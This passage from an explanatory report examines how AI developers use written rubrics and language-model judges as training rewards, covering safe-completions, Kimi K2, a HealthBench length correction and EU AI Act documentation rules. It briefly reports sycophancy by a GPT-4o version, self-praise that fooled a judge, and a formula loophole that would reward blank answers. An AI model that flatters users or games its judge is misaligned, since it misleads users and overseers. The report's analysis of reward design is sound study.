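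These results depended on a capable grader. The largest model judged the propositions correctly 93.6% of the time, and the smallest only 43.8%. They also depended on the mix of training prompts. The policy replied in a poor style to people at risk of self-harm until the researchers added more prompts of that kind. Reading the reward would not have revealed this cause or its remedy.

OpenAI warns that shifting safety checks from people to language models "can reduce human oversight". Annotators read the responses they rate, so a developer who relies on rules and a language-model grader instead may have fewer people reading what its model writes.

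OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a different design, used for GPT-5. Earlier models were trained to decide from the request whether to answer fully or refuse. That works badly for a question about igniting fireworks, which could come from someone planning a display or someone building a bomb. The new reward penalizes responses that violate the safety policy, and penalizes serious violations more. It rewards safe responses for being helpful, including refusals that include a reason and offer safe alternatives. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3, an earlier model with refusal training, and that controlled experiments also favored the new method. OpenAI does not say in the announcement whether written criteria or a learned score measures helpfulness.

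### Rubrics in released models

Moonshot, a Chinese company, has been more open about the criteria it used for Kimi K2, released in 2025. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) describes how, for tasks without a checkable answer, one copy of K2 used written rubrics to compare pairs of responses from another copy. The criteria include clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity. A tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean also lists bans on opening with praise and on explaining why the response is good.

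The ban on self-justification covers the self-praise that misled the judge in *AdvancedIF*. The ban on opening praise would catch a compliment in the first line, but not a response that validates a user's baseless fears or encourages a reckless decision, which were among the more worrying habits of the April version of GPT-4o.

K2's reward depended only partly on written criteria. Moonshot first trained the judge to compare responses using public and in-house preference data, so annotators' unstated tastes may have affected how it applied the criteria. Moonshot then kept updating the judge during training, using tasks with checkable answers. The judge could therefore have applied the same sentence in the rubric differently early and late in the run, and an auditor would need copies of the judge from both periods. According to Kimi, the model's website, Moonshot also used task rubrics to select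 training data, with a language model judging which simulated tool-use sessions were good enough to include.

Rubicon-Preview is another open-weight model trained on rubric rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* compares it with the paper's own policy, which started from the same Qwen3 model but trained on a mix of rubrics and other scores. The paper reports more consistent gains from the mix. Outsiders can repeat a comparison like this when both models are open, but with ChatGPT they can test only the finished product.

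### Length in health evaluations

OpenAI has published one clear case of adding a missing quality to a rubric-based measure. HealthBench tends to favor long answers, much as the rubrics in the medical experiment of Mahmoud and colleagues did. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company corrects for length:

adjusted score = original score − k · (length − 2,000) / 500

Length is in characters, and k is 2.99 points on HealthBench.

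| Model | Average length | Original score | Adjusted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest original score and the lowest adjusted score. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and the correction required no change to the thousands of criteria physicians wrote.

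OpenAI estimated k by running several of its models at different verbosity settings, so k reflects how many points extra text usually earns. The correction doesn't measure whether an answer is concise or how much extra text bothers a patient. On HealthBench Professional, which tests advice to clinicians, k is 1.47. It is only 0.20 on the criteria that reflect a consensus of physicians, perhaps because the models already score about 95 there and have little left to gain.

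A developer would also need to change the formula before safely using it as a reward. It gives a bonus to answers shorter than 2,000 characters, so a blank response that scored zero on the rubric would receive about 12 points on HealthBench. OpenAI presents the formula only as a correction to its evaluation and doesn't say whether any training reward includes something similar.

The system card also shows why length matters even when accuracy improves. In conversations where users had flagged factual errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. But its responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because each one contained more claims.

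OpenAI's published material on health rubrics is about measurement. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 responses and that their feedback becomes rubrics for judging quality. If OpenAI also trained on those rubrics, high scores on them would be weaker evidence of good advice. As a separate check, a panel of physicians compared the model's responses with ones written by other physicians and rated the model's higher.

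### Published values and actual rewards

OpenAI says that agreement with its Model Spec is one of several things it considers when designing reward signals, along with correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, so the Model Spec is not itself a description of the reward. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and said that Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Both documents are public, but outsiders can't see OpenAI's reward signals, their weights or the resulting scores. They also can't see Anthropic's rankings or tell how much the rankings counted in training.

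A public statement of values still helps outsiders by giving them a standard to judge replies against. A user who received a sycophantic reply in April 2025 could point to the passage in the statement that the reply violated. But finding out which reward had encouraged the reply required records that only OpenAI had.

The European Union's AI Act lets regulators ask about the reward itself. Under Annex XI, the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose AI models must keep includes "what the model is designed to optimise for". Article 53 requires providers to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, and those bodies must keep it confidential. The duty has applied to newly released models since August 2025. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

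The public has no right to read the documentation required by Annex XI of the EU AI Act. Companies that build products on a model receive the information listed in Annex XII, which doesn't include what the model is designed to optimize for. Annex XI requires the provider to document this but doesn't specify how much detail to give. A provider might say that it optimizes for helpful and harmless responses without listing a single criterion, naming the judge or explaining how it combines the signals. The AI Office can request further information under Article 91, but its staff would have to know which records to ask for.
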